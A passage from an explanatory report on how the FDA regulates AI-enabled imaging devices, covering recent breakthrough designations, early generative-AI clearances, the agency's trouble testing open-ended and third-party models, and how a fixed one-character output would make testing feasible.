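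- Aidoc in June, for preliminary reports covering more than 100 findings, according to Reuter (2026), in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*.
- Harrison.ai in November, as the company announced in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026).

The first clearances of generative software are also recent. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* found no sign that the agency had authorised any generative AI device at the time of writing. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, UpDoc announced a clearance on 25 June 2026 for what it calls the first medical software with patient-facing language models. None of these decisions clears a general-purpose model such as GPT-6 or Gemini 4 to diagnose disease from images.

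A general-purpose model would be hard to assess under the FDA's existing approach. In a discussion paper open for comment until 19 October 2026, the agency acknowledges that methods designed for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative devices. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026) reports that the range of possible questions and replies may be too large to sample. According to Digital Health Insights, the agency compares such a device to a medical student, who cannot be tested on every possible patient.

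Manufacturers face a further difficulty when they build on another company's model. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that developers of such models disclose their training data and testing to varying degrees. The FDA pointed out in a summary for a 2024 advisory meeting that a device may query a model that is not itself a medical device and that changes often. A hospital could then get different answers from a product whose own software had not changed.

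The one-character format would remove part of this difficulty. A product that accepted only frontal chest radiographs, always sent the same prompt and returned 1 or 0 would have a limited range of inputs and only two possible outputs, whatever model it used. Its manufacturer could test it on a representative sample of patients, as with older software, provided that it kept the model version fixed and repeated the test for any new version.
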